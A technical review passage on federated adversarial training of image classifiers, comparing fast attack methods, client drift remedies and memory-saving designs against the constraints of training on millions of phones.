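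The larger difference is how much training each device does. In the benchmark, one model made about 38,000 updates on CIFAR-10 and used each image 100 times, so FGSM-PGI could reuse each image's perturbation 99 times. A phone that makes a single pass of ten updates uses no image twice. The benchmark's learning rate also follows one schedule over all 100 epochs, while a phone trains for only a short part of such a schedule. The training images come in random order from one pool, so the results don't show how the methods perform when clients' data differ.

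Weight averaging would have almost no effect within such a short turn. If the average starts from the model the server sent, ten updates replace only 1 − 0.9995¹⁰, or 0.5%, of it. To get the benefit seen in the benchmark, the server would have to average the shared model over many rounds.

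## What happens when clients train adversarially

In federated adversarial training, each client trains its own copy of the model on adversarial versions of its own images, and the server averages the copies. Experiments usually find a small loss of robustness when all clients have a similar mix of images, and a large loss when they hold different classes. But most of these experiments use 5 to 100 clients that take part in training repeatedly, unlike phones.

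### Each client attacks its own copy

On paper, the goal of training stays the same. Every image has its own perturbation, so the worst-case loss over all the data is an average of the clients' worst-case losses:

min over θ of Σₖ (nₖ / n) · Fₖ(θ)

Here Fₖ is the average worst-case loss on client k's nₖ images, and n is the total number of images. If every client computed one gradient at the shared weights and the server averaged the gradients, the result would be an ordinary step of adversarial training on a large minibatch. Federated training differs from this when clients make several updates between averages.

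Suppose two clients start from a linear model that gives some pixel a weight of 0.1, and a high score is correct for both clients' images. Local training moves the weight to 0.3 on the first client and to −0.2 on the second. To lower the score, the first client's attack now darkens the pixel and the second client's attack brightens it. The server averages the two weights to 0.05, so brightening the pixel raises the averaged model's score. At this pixel, the second client has been training against a perturbation that helps the averaged model.

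Client drift also occurs in standard training, but adversarial training can reinforce it. Aldahdooh and colleagues explain that each attack targets one client's biased model, and that training on the resulting examples can increase the bias. In *Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning*, Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2023) measured more drift on CIFAR-10 when clients used stronger attacks. Robust accuracy fell sharply late in their runs with five clients, but not in centralised training. Drift may not be the only reason, since a client with a fifth of the images also overfits more easily.

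### The first experiments

*FAT* (Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues, 2020) divided three datasets equally among 51 clients. All clients took part in every round and attacked half of each minibatch with PGD.

| Data | Attack | Centralised, clean | Centralised, robust | Federated, clean | Federated, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PGD-40 | 99.15% | 92.76% | 99.09% | 90.92% |
| Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) | PGD-15 | 89.33% | 80.35% | 88.67% | 69.41% |
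| CIFAR-10 | PGD-10 | 75.20% | 38.58% | 70.29% | 35.59% |

Robust accuracy fell by 2 to 3 points on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and by 11 on Fashion-MNIST. This was an easy test for federated learning, at least on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, because each client returned its model after a single minibatch of 64 images. A round therefore resembled one training step on 51 × 64 = 3,264 images, and the clients' models had hardly any time to diverge.

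A more realistic test used handwritten characters in 62 classes from 3,500 people, each treated as a client. In each of 2,500 rounds, three clients made one pass over their own images, with up to 40 attack steps. Training failed to converge when half or all of each minibatch was adversarial. Centralised training on the same data also failed to converge, so federation wasn't the cause.

Starting with fewer adversarial examples solved this problem. Clients attacked 10% of each minibatch for the first 200 rounds and 80% after that, and the model reached 72.28% clean accuracy and 33.69% robust accuracy, compared with 82.11% and 37.21% for centralised adversarial training. When clients switched to 50% instead of 80%, robust accuracy was only 27.68%, and switching at round 400 slowed convergence. Zizzo and colleagues found these settings by trial and error, and they point out that such a search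 isn't always possible when nobody can see the data. The models lost another 10% to 20% of robust accuracy under a stronger attack with 100 steps and 40 random restarts.

Malicious clients can remove a model's robustness while leaving its clean accuracy mostly intact. Some servers guard against them with a trimmed mean, which averages only the values closest to the median for each weight. On MNIST, 24 malicious clients out of 51 still cut robust accuracy from 92.82% to 46.20%, while clean accuracy stayed at 93.98%. Krum, a defence that picks a single client's update, did worse. The attackers got Krum to accept a model that seemed to have 82% robust accuracy under ordinary PGD but had 0.29% under an attack adapted to the model.

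### Drift and the number of local passes

*Adversarial training in communication constrained federated learning* (Shah, Dube and colleagues, 2021) used PGD-10 training on 2, 5 or 10 clients, all of which took part in every round. In the uneven split of CIFAR-10 among five clients, 92% of each client's images came from two classes. These are the results with one local pass per round. NIN and VGG-9 are convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, and EMNIST is a set of handwritten letters and digits.

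| Model | Data | Standard training, clean | Adversarial training, clean | Adversarial training, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIN | Centralised | 88% | 75% | 42% |
| | Even | 87% | 74.5% | 42% |
| | Uneven | 78.5% | 67% | 36% |
| VGG-9 | Centralised | 91% | 75% | 44% |
| | Even | 90% | 75% | 44% |
| | Uneven | 86% | 68.5% | 36% |
| EMNIST network | Centralised | 87% | 84.5% | 72% |
| | Even | 86.5% | 84% | 72% |
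| | Uneven | 82.5% | 84% | 58% |

Federated training barely reduced accuracy when data was split evenly among clients, but robust accuracy fell by 6 to 14 points when the split was uneven. Shah and colleagues write that uneven data hurt adversarial training much more than standard training, which their figures support only for robust accuracy. Clean accuracy fell more with adversarial training than with standard training for VGG-9, but less for the other two networks.

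One study measured drift by comparing clients' models using SVCCA, a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two networks represent the same inputs. Scores were generally lower after adversarial training than after standard training, especially in layers near the output. The study compared only two of the five clients, and each client made 50 passes over its local data per round, far more than a phone would make.

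Adversarial training also needed more rounds. NIN converged within 300 rounds with standard training and took about 800 with adversarial training. More local passes per round sped up early progress, but robust accuracy then dropped. The examples that clients generate late in training matter most for the final model, and by then the clients' models had diverged too much.

Their method, FedDynAT, therefore starts with many local passes and reduces the number over time:

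Eₜ = E₀ · γ^⌊t/F⌋

Eₜ is the number of passes in round t. With E₀ = 50, γ = 0.5 and F = 5, clients make 50 passes in each of the first five rounds, 25 in each of the next five, and so on. FedDynAT also adds a penalty, taken from the earlier method FedCurv, that keeps each client's weights close to the other clients' previous weights, particularly those most important to the other clients. The penalty requires clients to upload an importance value for every weight, which doubles the upload.

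| Clients | Training (NIN, uneven data) | Rounds | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | One pass per round | 800 | 67.5% | 36.0% |
| 5 | FedDynAT | 100 | 66.8% | 35.9% |
| 10 | One pass per round | 1,400 (not converged) | 52.7% | 31.2% |
| 10 | FedDynAT | 100 | 62.6% | 33.3% |

Most of the gain came from the schedule. After 50 rounds with five clients, robust accuracy was 27.8% with a fixed number of passes, 34.8% with the schedule alone, and 35.3% with both the schedule and the penalty. The first figure is a weak baseline because Shah and colleagues chose the fixed number of passes to maximize clean accuracy rather than robust accuracy.

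FedDynAT saves more communication than computation. With the schedule above, and at least one pass in every round, a client makes 550 to 600 passes in 100 rounds, only about 30% fewer than the 800 passes this schedule replaces. In the first round, each of five clients processes 500,000 images, 2,500 times as many as a phone that makes one pass over 200 images. If a client can make only one pass per round, as Aldahdooh and colleagues note, the schedule cannot reduce the number of passes.

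### When clients hold different classes

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning*, used 100 clients, of which a random ten took part in each round. They trained with PGD and a budget of about 8/255 on CIFAR-10. In the uneven split, some clients had no images at all of certain classes. Robust accuracy here is under AutoAttack:

| Training | Even, clean | Even, robust | Uneven, clean | Uneven, robust |
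|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 58.75% | 22.09% | 15.27% | 8.63% |
| TRADES | 68.58% | 20.89% | 46.30% | 17.85% |
| AVMixup | 70.28% | 22.25% | 48.23% | 19.43% |
| DBFAT | 72.21% | 24.25% | 52.24% | 21.20% |

With uneven data, plain PGD training did little better than guessing. That result may be unusually bad, since PGD training reached 46.84% clean accuracy on uneven data in another comparison in the same paper. AVMixup, which trains on mixtures of clean and adversarial images, is a better baseline. DBFAT, the method Zhang and colleagues propose, beat AVMixup by 4 points of clean accuracy and 1.8 points of robust accuracy.

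DBFAT changes the local loss in two ways:

ρ · CE( f(x + δ), y ) + β · KL( f(x + δ) ‖ f_global(x) )

CE is the usual cross-entropy loss. The second term penalises differences between the client model's output on a perturbed image and the server model's output on the clean one. This limits drift because all clients in a round have the same reference. It also adds little computation. A client could avoid keeping a second copy of the model by computing the reference outputs before its first update, while its weights are still the server's.

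The weight ρ is supposed to emphasise images close to the decision boundary. If image i needs dᵢ attack steps before the model gets it wrong, then

ρᵢ = 1 − dᵢ / Σⱼ dⱼ

In a minibatch of four images that need 1, 2, 3 and 4 steps, the weights are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. In a larger minibatch, the total number of steps is higher and all the weights are closer to 1. With 64 images that need five steps on average, an image that needs one step gets a weight of 0.997 and one that needs ten gets 0.969, so the formula as written hardly changes the training. Yet removing the weights lowered average robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 27.80% to 25.89%, while removing the second term lowered it only to 26.84%. Either the program used a different formula, or differences of this size are within the variation between runs.

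SFAT, from Zhu and colleagues, changes how the server weights clients. It multiplies the share of clients with a low adversarial loss by 1 + α and the share of the others by 1 − α. With α = 0.5, a favoured client counts three times as much as another of the same size. Favouring clients with a high loss instead increased the drift. SFAT's drawback is that the people whose images the model handles worst have the least influence on it. *CalFAT* (2022) deals with missing classes on the client, by adjusting the model's scores in favour of classes the client rarely sees.

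### Transformers and drift correction in 2026

Aldahdooh and colleagues tested 12 vision transformers with five clients, all taking part in each of 50 rounds. Clients made one pass per round and attacked half of each minibatch with PGD-7. These are the robust accuracies for a small transformer under the same attack:

| Averaging method | Even data | Four classes per client | Two classes per client |
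|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 35.57% | 29.62% | 10.83% |
| FedProx | 28.82% | 22.01% | 6.89% |
| SCAFFOLD | 35.71% | 20.25% | 7.78% |
| FedWAvg, q = 10 | – | 29.37% | 14.01% |

Adversarial training was more sensitive to uneven data here. Going from even data to four classes per client lowered clean accuracy by 1.3 points with standard training and by 7.6 points with adversarial training.

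FedProx and SCAFFOLD are meant to reduce drift. FedProx penalises distance from the server's model, and SCAFFOLD corrects each local update using an estimate of the direction in which all clients are moving. Both did worse than plain averaging on uneven data, although SCAFFOLD matched it on even data. FedProx may have done worse because its penalty strength came from earlier work on standard training. Zhang and colleagues found that, with a convolutional network, either method changed the robust accuracy of PGD training on uneven data by less than a point. SCAFFOLD is also a poor fit for phones because each client must store a correction as large as the model between rounds.

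Aldahdooh and colleagues propose FedWAvg, which compares the last layer of each client's model with that of the server's. If c is the cosine between the two, the client's weight in the average is proportional to e^(qc). With q = 10, a client with a cosine of 0.99 counts about 2.5 times as much as one with 0.90. They prove that this weighting never increases the average drift of the last layer, measured by direction, but not that it improves robustness. FedWAvg was more robust than plain averaging for ten of the 12 models when each client had two classes, but for only three when each had four.

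### Giving clients a common set of images

Clients drift less if their data become more alike. In *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*, Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD-7, using 5 or 10 clients that all took part in every round. They first compared eleven activation functions in centralised training and chose ReLU for the federated runs. The best function depended on the learning rate schedule. ReLU had the highest robust accuracy with a fixed learning rate (67.96%), but when the learning rate fell during training, ReLU reached 50.67% and Softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, reached 58.86%.

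When each of ten clients had images of only one class, the federated model's clean accuracy was close to chance, at 10.97%. Dang and colleagues then gave every client 500 shared images per class, which raised clean accuracy to 67.42% and accuracy under FGSM attacks from 1.61% to 41.18%.

This remedy mostly changes the problem instead of solving it. Each client received 5,000 shared images, more than the 4,000 it had of its own, and a server with that many representative, labelled images could do much of the training itself.

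The robustness figures are also doubtful. The main attack is FGSM, and Dang and colleagues add random noise to the test images, which can disrupt the perturbations. In one run, the model scored 77% under PGD but 66.23% on clean images. A proper attack can't make a model more accurate. With two classes per client and no sharing, the paper reports a clean accuracy of 26.67% in one place and 57.82% in another.

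Clients can also share adversarial examples. In *Ensemble Federated Adversarial Training with Non-IID data* (Luo, Zhu and colleagues, 2021), they make these from public images and exchange them. The method is designed only for attackers who don't know the model's weights. Luo and colleagues consider this the normal case, but it isn't in cross-device learning, where every participating phone receives the weights. *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning* (Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) studies the related danger that examples made on one client's model also fool other clients' models.

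### How these clients differ from phones

The last row of this table is the earlier example of a phone population.

| Set-up | Clients | Taking part per round | Turns per client | Attack in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zizzo and colleagues, main tests | 51 | All | One per round | PGD-10 to PGD-40 |
| Shah and colleagues | 2 to 10 | All | 20 to 1,400 | PGD-10 |
| Zhu and colleagues | 5 | All | One per round | PGD |
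| Zhang and colleagues | 100 | 10 | One per ten rounds | PGD |
| Dang and colleagues | 5 or 10 | All | 50 or 100 | PGD-7 |
| Aldahdooh and colleagues | 5 | All | 50 | PGD-7 |
| Zizzo and colleagues, handwriting | 3,500 | 3 | About 2 | Up to PGD-40 |
| Phone population | 10 million | 300 | 0.03 | – |

Recent work is no closer to the last row. *Personalized Projected Ascent for Federated Stackelberg Optimization* (2026), which perturbs the internal representations of text, still uses ten clients that all take part in each of 100 rounds. Some work has moved towards attacks that need less computation. In *SAFE* (2026), a method for brain-computer interfaces, clients use FGSM because their computing power is limited.

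Frequent participation makes the results too optimistic for phones. In the experiments by Aldahdooh and colleagues, each client holds 10,000 images and trains on each one 50 times, while a phone that trains at all might use each image only once. Having every client take part in every round also leaves out clients that drop out or run out of time.

Drift could be a smaller problem on phones than these experiments suggest, and the lack of repeated training could be a bigger one. A client in Shah and colleagues' experiments makes 313 updates in one pass, while a phone may make only ten, so the phone's model has much less time to drift. Averaging over 300 phones also covers the classes more evenly than averaging over five clients with two classes each.

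The handwriting test by Zizzo and colleagues comes closest to real conditions. Its clients took part about twice each on average, and roughly 12% never took part. Robust accuracy still came within 4 points of centralised training, so a model can become fairly robust even when each client trains only once or twice. But the images were small and simple, and a typical phone in the example population would take part about 70 times less often.

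## Which fast methods suit cross-device learning

Single-step attacks suit phones best because they take little computation and need nothing from an earlier turn. Free-m uses its computation on a small share of a client's images. ATTA and FGSM-EP reuse an image's perturbation when the image comes up again, which on most phones can happen only within a single turn. The server could instead send a shared perturbation with the model, but this would help only as the starting point for another attack.

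Nobody appears to have published a federated run of Free-m or YOPO, and probably nobody has published one of ATTA or FGSM-PGI either. The conclusions about these methods are therefore inferences from centralised results and conditions on phones. A few federated experiments do reuse perturbations in related ways.

### Methods against limits

A method for phones must work with little computation per round, little memory, images that rarely recur, and long waits that make stored data stale. The table applies these limits to a client like those Tang and colleagues simulated, with 500 small images and time for 30 standard training steps on minibatches of 64. The third column shows how many images each method could process in that time, counting an image once per pass.

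| Method | Computation per minibatch (standard = 1) | Images processed | Extra memory | Works on images seen once | Needs data from an earlier turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-10 | 7.7 | 250 | Almost none | Yes | No |
| Free-8 | 8 | 240 | Almost none | Yes, by replaying them | No |
| YOPO-5-3 | 5.1 | 380 | Almost none | Yes | No |
| ATTA-1 | 1.7 | 1,150 | One perturbation per image | Only as a plain single step | Yes, unless the client makes several passes |
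| FGSM-EP | 2.3 | 820 | One perturbation per image, second set of activations | Only as a plain single step | Yes, unless the client makes several passes |
| FGSM-BP | 2.3 | 820 | Second set of activations | Yes | No |
| FGSM-UAP | 2.3 | 820 | Second set of activations | Yes | No, and the server could supply a start |
| FGSM with random start, N-FGSM | 1.7 | 1,150 | Almost none | Yes | No |
| Universal perturbation only | 1.0 | 1,920 | Almost none | Yes | No, and the server could supply a start |

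The second set of activations is for the output regulariser. "Almost none" leaves out a difference on devices that swap. Free-8 and YOPO keep activations in every full pass, while PGD-10 can use lighter attack passes.

### Many images or many replays

Thirty standard steps on minibatches of 64 process 30 × 64 = 1,920 images, so each of the client's 500 images is used nearly four times. Free-8 takes eight steps on each minibatch, so with the same computation it processes only 30 / 8 = 3.75 minibatches, or 240 images, and leaves more than half of the client's data unused in that turn. On a phone with 200 images and time for ten standard steps on minibatches of 20, Free-8 would use only 25 images.

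Replay is useful on a phone because the model gets eight updates instead of one from an image that may never come up again, and the perturbation usually becomes stronger over the replays. But a client with enough time can also reuse its images by making more passes over its data, with new crops and flips each time. PGD-10 trains on about as many images as Free-8 in the same time and uses a stronger attack, although it makes only four model updates instead of 30.

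The main drawback of replay is the loss of variety, which lowered clean accuracy even in centralised tests, where the models trained on the whole dataset repeatedly. Replay also seems to need smaller weight updates. Among their baselines, Teymourian and colleagues reduced the maximum learning rate only for Free-8, to 0.04, on the advice of Wong and colleagues.

Replay could also increase client drift. Free-8 makes as many updates as standard training but bases them on about half of the client's images, so the model may move further towards what suits those images. A full pass with Free-8 makes eight times as many updates as a standard pass. Shah and colleagues found that extra local passes lowered robust accuracy late in training, and replays might have a similar effect.

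The lack of variety on each phone may matter less with many clients than with five, because averaging over many clients should limit the damage. Ten clients with 240 images each contribute 2,400 images to a round, and 300 clients contribute 72,000.

Even so, replay seems poorly suited to a device's short training turn. FGSM with a random start can train on all 500 images twice in the time Free-8 takes to train on half of them, and it was about as robust as Free-8 in Wong and colleagues' centralised runs. Free-4 would train on 480 images in that time, but it was almost six points less robust than Free-8 in the original CIFAR-10 experiments.

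### Perturbations that wait for the next turn

A perturbation stored on a phone helps the next time that phone trains only if the model is still similar to the one used to compute it. A client waits an average of 10 rounds between turns if the server draws 10 of 100 clients per round, and 1,000 rounds if it draws 1,000 of a million. The table adds the phone population from the earlier example and assumes 30 local steps per round.

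| Clients per round | Average wait | Local steps during the wait | Chance of at least two turns in 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 10 rounds | 300 | Almost 100% |
| 1,000 of 1 million | 1,000 rounds | 30,000 | 26% |
| 300 of 10 million | 33,000 rounds | 1 million | 0.04% |

In centralised training, ATTA reuses a perturbation after one epoch. An epoch on CIFAR-10 took 383 updates in Pan and Yao's benchmark, so a wait of 300 steps is no longer than the method was designed for. With a million clients, the wait is 30,000 steps, nearly as long as the benchmark's entire training run of about 38,000 updates. The number of steps is only a rough measure of how much the model changes, because averaging cancels some of each client's changes and the weights move less when the learning rate is low. But the difference is large enough that a successful test of stored perturbations with 100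 clients would be little evidence that they work on phones.

Kairouz and colleagues note in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* that most phones are unlikely to train twice, so they are unlikely to reuse perturbations saved from an earlier round. Howlader and colleagues designed their method to keep nothing on the device between rounds, and they warn that SCAFFOLD's stored corrections are out of date by the time a client returns.

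When clients return every round, stored perturbations can work very well. Darzi, Dubost and colleagues (2023) showed this from the attacker's side in *The Hidden Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Medical Federated Learning*. Three clients trained a classifier of medical images together for 50 rounds, and one of them built up a perturbation over the last ten. After training, it took a single attack step from that perturbation. These are the shares of images whose predicted class changed, averaged over the clients:

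| Images | One step from the stored perturbation | PGD-20 | PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meningioma (brain scans) | 63.92% | 27.52% | 32.99% |
| Glioma (brain scans) | 70.55% | 51.83% | 63.77% |
| Lymph node tissue | 90.92% | 60.98% | 82.27% |

On the meningioma images, the single step took 0.2 seconds per batch and PGD-40 took 6.8, not counting the work done during training. However, the comparison put PGD at a disadvantage, because the budget was 0.05 and the step size 0.001, so 20 steps could move a pixel by at most 0.02. Darzi and colleagues had found that steps of 0.005 worked best. A single step of 0.001 can hardly have contributed much, so nearly all the effect came from the stored perturbation.

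A server could shorten the wait by selecting the same phones again. *Strategies for Improving Communication Efficiency in Distributed and Federated Learning* (Yi, 2025) describes Cohort-Squeeze, which keeps one group of clients for several communication rounds to reduce total communication. A stored perturbation would then be only one round old. But the phones would have to stay available for longer, and frequent participation weakens the privacy guarantee that Google protects with a timer.

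Reusing perturbations within a turn avoids all this. A client with 500 images returns to each one after about eight updates instead of 383, so the old perturbation should still fit the model well. But ATTA-1 makes only 2.3 passes in the time of 30 standard steps, so it can reuse each perturbation only once or twice, which gives the perturbation little time to improve.

### One perturbation per client

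The closest thing to a federated run of Free-m is FedRobust, a method that Reisizadeh, Farnia and colleagues (2020) presented in *Robust Federated Learning*. They wanted a model that copes with differences between devices, such as cameras that vary in brightness or contrast. Client i therefore looks for one harmful change to apply to all its images:

x → Λᵢx + δᵢ

The matrix Λᵢ mixes the pixel values of an image, and δᵢ is a perturbation that is the same for every image. A penalty keeps δᵢ small and Λᵢ close to the identity matrix, which would leave the image unchanged. The client improves Λᵢ and δᵢ by gradient steps as it updates the weights. It sends only the weights to the server and keeps Λᵢ and δᵢ for the next round. As in Free-m, the attack carries over from minibatch to minibatch, so it needs only a few steps each time.

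Reisizadeh and colleagues tested FedRobust with ten clients that all took part throughout, each holding 5,000 images from CIFAR-10 or MNIST. FedRobust took two attack steps per weight update. On CIFAR-10, it trained four times as fast as federated PGD-10 training and was about as robust to PGD attacks in almost all cases. Most of the speed-up comes from taking fewer attack steps, since by the K + 1 rule the speed-up would be 11 / 3, or about 3.7 times.

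This is encouraging for reuse in general, but FedRobust wouldn't work on phones in this form. Each client improves its own Λᵢ and δᵢ throughout training, so a phone that takes part only once would have to start from scratch. The matrix Λᵢ also takes 38 MB for a CIFAR-10 image (3,072 × 3,072 entries), and would take 91 GB for a 224 by 224 colour image.

The robustness result is also weaker evidence than it looks. FedRobust matched both single-step training and PGD-10, so the test may have been too easy to separate strong methods from weak ones. The test also limited the total length of the perturbation rather than the change to each pixel.

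### A shared perturbation from the server

A perturbation stored on the server doesn't go stale while a phone waits to train again. The server sends it out with the model, the clients update both, and the server averages both. Sharma, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Federated Minimax Optimization*, a mainly theoretical paper. Twenty clients trained VGG11, a smaller relative of VGG16, on a very uneven split of CIFAR-10. All images shared one perturbation with a total length of at most 1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the perturbation is spread evenly, that limit is about 4.6/255 per value.

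The clients took 1, 5 or 10 local steps between averages. With more local steps, the model needed fewer rounds to reach the same robust accuracy. This reduction is limited because the clients' perturbations drift apart as well as their weights. *A Communication-efficient Algorithm with Linear Convergence for Federated Minimax Learning* (2022) describes such local training as either fast but inaccurate or accurate but slow.

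In those tests, every client took part in every round. A follow-up, *Federated Minimax Optimization with Client Heterogeneity* (Sharma, Panda and Joshi, 2023), sampled 5, 10 or all 15 clients per round. Robust accuracy was lower when fewer clients took part and when the data was more uneven.

The theory in the follow-up suggests that the number of clients per round matters more than how often each one returns. With n clients in total, P of them per round and T rounds, one of its bounds contains an error from partial participation that is proportional to

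( (n − P) / ((n − 1) · P · T) )^(1/4)

if the clients' weights and numbers of local steps stay the same. For 10 of 100 clients, (n − P) / ((n − 1) · P) is 0.09, and for 1,000 of a million it is 0.001. So a shared perturbation could do better with a million phones than with 100 clients, although each phone returns far less often. The proof assumes that the loss is concave in the perturbation, which is not generally true of neural networks.

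The same paper also deals with clients that complete different numbers of local steps, as phones would. If two clients hold equal amounts of data but one takes two local steps and the other takes five, simple averaging gives the second about 71% of the influence. If phones trained for a fixed time, one that is ten times as fast would have about ten times the influence. Sharma and colleagues correct this by dividing each client's update by its number of local steps. This would be useful for any adversarial training with a time limit, because the attack makes slow phones complete even fewer steps.

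#### What it would cost to send

For small images, a shared perturbation adds almost nothing to the communication. For larger images, the cost depends on how many perturbations the server sends:

| Perturbations sent | Size in 32-bit numbers | Size of the model |
|---|---|---|
| One, 32 × 32 images | 12 kB | 61 MB (VGG16) |
| One per class, 10 classes, 32 × 32 images | 123 kB | 61 MB (VGG16) |
| One, 224 × 224 images | 0.6 MB | 86 MB (ResNet34) |
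| One per class, 256 classes, 224 × 224 images | 154 MB | 86 MB (ResNet34) |

Using eight-bit numbers would reduce these sizes to a quarter, but one perturbation per class would still be a considerable burden with many classes and large images.

The server would also have to update the perturbation regularly. According to *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021), training on a fixed, precomputed universal perturbation improves robustness only marginally, even against other universal perturbations.

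#### Privacy

A client improves the perturbation using gradients computed on its own images, so if it has only a few images, the perturbation it returns could reveal something about them, such as their classes. The weight update already carries this risk, but the perturbation would be a second source of information. Secure aggregation, which lets the server see only the sum of the clients' updates, could protect both, since the server needs only the average. A differential privacy guarantee would also have to cover both.

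Sending the perturbation to every phone also gives users a ready-made attack on the model. This probably matters little, because anyone with the model's weights can compute a stronger one.

The server could avoid the privacy problem by computing the perturbation itself on public images. Clients would download it, use it as a starting point and return only their weights.

#### How much it would help

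The PGD-20 results of Shafahi and colleagues showed that a universal perturbation is too weak to be the whole attack. It works well as a starting point for FGSM, but a phone can make its own starting point, as FGSM-BP does from the previous minibatch. With ten minibatches per turn, FGSM-BP lacks such a start only for the first, so a perturbation from the server might improve little more than that minibatch. That benefit seems too small to justify an extra upload, though a download alone would do no harm.

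### SAFE and the choice of a single step

*SAFE*, the method for brain-computer interfaces, is the clearest example of a federated method that uses a single-step attack to save computation on the clients. Each client holds one person's brain signals. The experiments used 7 to 13 clients, depending on the dataset. In each of 100 rounds, half of the clients made two passes over their data.

In SAFE, clients train on FGSM examples, keep their own batch normalisation parameters, and briefly perturb the model's weights before each update, which makes the model less sensitive to small changes in those weights. The table shows the effect of different combinations of these techniques on two datasets. Accuracy under attack is an average over FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack.

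| Training | Imagined movements (6 classes), clean | Under attack | Responses to stimuli (2 classes), clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 35.53% | 10.28% | 77.15% | 67.04% |
| With FGSM | 26.11% | 20.27% | 79.19% | 72.62% |
| With local normalisation | 42.27% | 12.94% | 81.23% | 70.95% |
| With both | 40.71% | 25.04% | 80.44% | 73.78% |
| SAFE (all three) | 41.86% | 27.75% | 81.62% | 75.11% |

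FGSM training alone raised accuracy under attack by 10 points on the first dataset and 5.6 points on the second. It also lowered clean accuracy on the first dataset by 9 points, but local normalisation more than made up for that loss.

SAFE's handling of normalisation parameters would be hard to transfer to phones. In each round, a client combines the server's model with its own normalisation parameters from the last round it took part in. A phone that first joins late in training has no such parameters, and one that returns after 1,000 rounds has parameters that fit a much older model.

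SAFE also takes more computation than FGSM alone, because perturbing the weights requires another full forward and backward pass. Each SAFE update takes about as much computation as 8 forward passes, compared with 5 for FGSM, which makes it 2.7 times as much as standard training.

SAFE takes its FGSM step from the original signal, which is the version most prone to catastrophic overfitting. The results show no sign of collapse, but the training was short. On the first dataset, a client makes about 30 steps per turn, or 3,000 successive steps over 100 rounds. In the CIFAR-10 run that Teymourian and colleagues followed, FGSM training began to collapse only after about 3,800 steps. That run used a very different network and data, so the comparison only hints that longer training might be less safe.

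### A collapse that no client notices

If a client is tested only with FGSM, a collapse in robustness would look like an improvement, because accuracy under FGSM suddenly rises. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that training with a one-step version of DeepFool, another attack, can collapse in the same way, so replacing FGSM with a different single-step method isn't enough to prevent it.

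The server might not detect the collapse either if it receives only weights and training losses, since Pan's collapsed weights had nearly the same training loss as the healthy average. Some averaging methods could make the problem worse. SFAT, for example, favours clients with a low adversarial loss. If clients measure that loss with FGSM, a collapsed client could have an unusually low loss and count for more than a healthy client of the same size.

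The model on a single phone is unlikely to collapse within one turn, because the phone may make only ten updates and the steep part of the collapse in Pan's run took 75 minibatches. The shared model is more at risk, because every client trains it against the same weak attack. At 30 steps per round, 75 steps take less than three rounds. Averaging might slow the collapse, but nobody seems to have tested this.

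The server is therefore the best place to look for a collapse. After each round, it can attack a small set of labelled images with PGD-50 or AutoAttack, which takes no computation on the phones. If robust accuracy drops, the server can go back to an earlier model and change the attack settings. However, the server's images may differ from those on people's phones, which could make the test less reliable. Pan found that some images became vulnerable well before most others.

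Each client could compute PertAlign on its own data, from gradients it already has, and return a single number for the server to average. SORA's step size depends on one running average, v, which the server could send with the model and update by averaging the values that come back. Ten updates replace 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%, of v, so even a short turn would change v noticeably. The phones could then adapt the attack together without storing anything between turns.

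## Sparing weak devices: training in parts, on stronger clients or on the server

Even a single-step attack adds two thirds to the computation of standard training, and it doesn't help a phone that can't fit the model in memory. Other designs change how much of the training each device does. In simulations, clients that attacked and trained only a few layers at a time produced a model about as robust as one from ordinary federated adversarial training. When only the stronger clients ran attacks, the model lost much of its robustness. Robust training on the server adds no work for phones, but the main test used noise and blur instead of adversarial examples. Training small additions to a large model reduces the upload far more than the computation.

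### Training a few layers at a time

To update a layer, a device normally needs a gradient that has passed back through every later layer. Decoupled learning avoids this by splitting the network into modules of a few layers each and attaching a small classifier, usually a single linear layer, to the end of each module. The classifier gives the module its own loss, so a device can train that module without loading the later ones.

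FADE, by Tang and colleagues, applies this idea to adversarial training. Each client cuts the network into as many modules as its memory requires and picks one at random in each round. It runs its images through the layers before that module, attacks the resulting features with PGD-10, and trains the module on the perturbed features. The server then averages each layer over the clients that trained it.

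Cutting VGG11 into two modules reduced the memory requirement by more than 40%, and cutting it into four by more than 70%. These figures include only the parameters a device loads, not activations, so the actual memory saving could be quite different. Computation fell by 50% to 75% compared with PGD-10 on the whole network.

The test on CIFAR-10 used 100 clients, with 30 taking part in each round. A fifth of the clients trained the whole network and the others trained single modules. Robust accuracy was 32.22% when the weaker clients used two modules and 29.33% when they used four, compared with 33.27% when every client trained the whole network. Clean accuracy stayed within two percentage points.

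### How FedProphet divides the network

In FADE, all the modules change at once, so the features that a module receives keep changing. FedProphet, a later method by Tang and colleagues, trains the modules in order. When a module stops improving, the server freezes its weights and moves on to the next.

The server adds layers to a module until the next layer would exceed the memory limit, then starts a new module. With limits of 60 MB for VGG16 and 224 MB for ResNet34, this splits each network into seven modules, each needing about 80% less memory than the whole network.

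The table shows the modules of VGG16. The last two columns give the computation for one minibatch as a multiple of a standard training step on the whole network. These figures are calculated from Tang and colleagues' operation counts and include one forward pass through the earlier modules, but not the small exits.

| Module | Layers | Memory | With PGD-10 | With a single-step attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
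| 1 | Convolutions 1–2 | 55.8 MB | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| 2 | Convolutions 3–5 | 46.1 MB | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| 3 | Convolutions 6–8 | 50.4 MB | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | Convolution 9 | 34.7 MB | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 5 | Convolution 10 | 33.1 MB | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 6 | Convolutions 11–12 | 59.3 MB | 0.8 | 0.4 |
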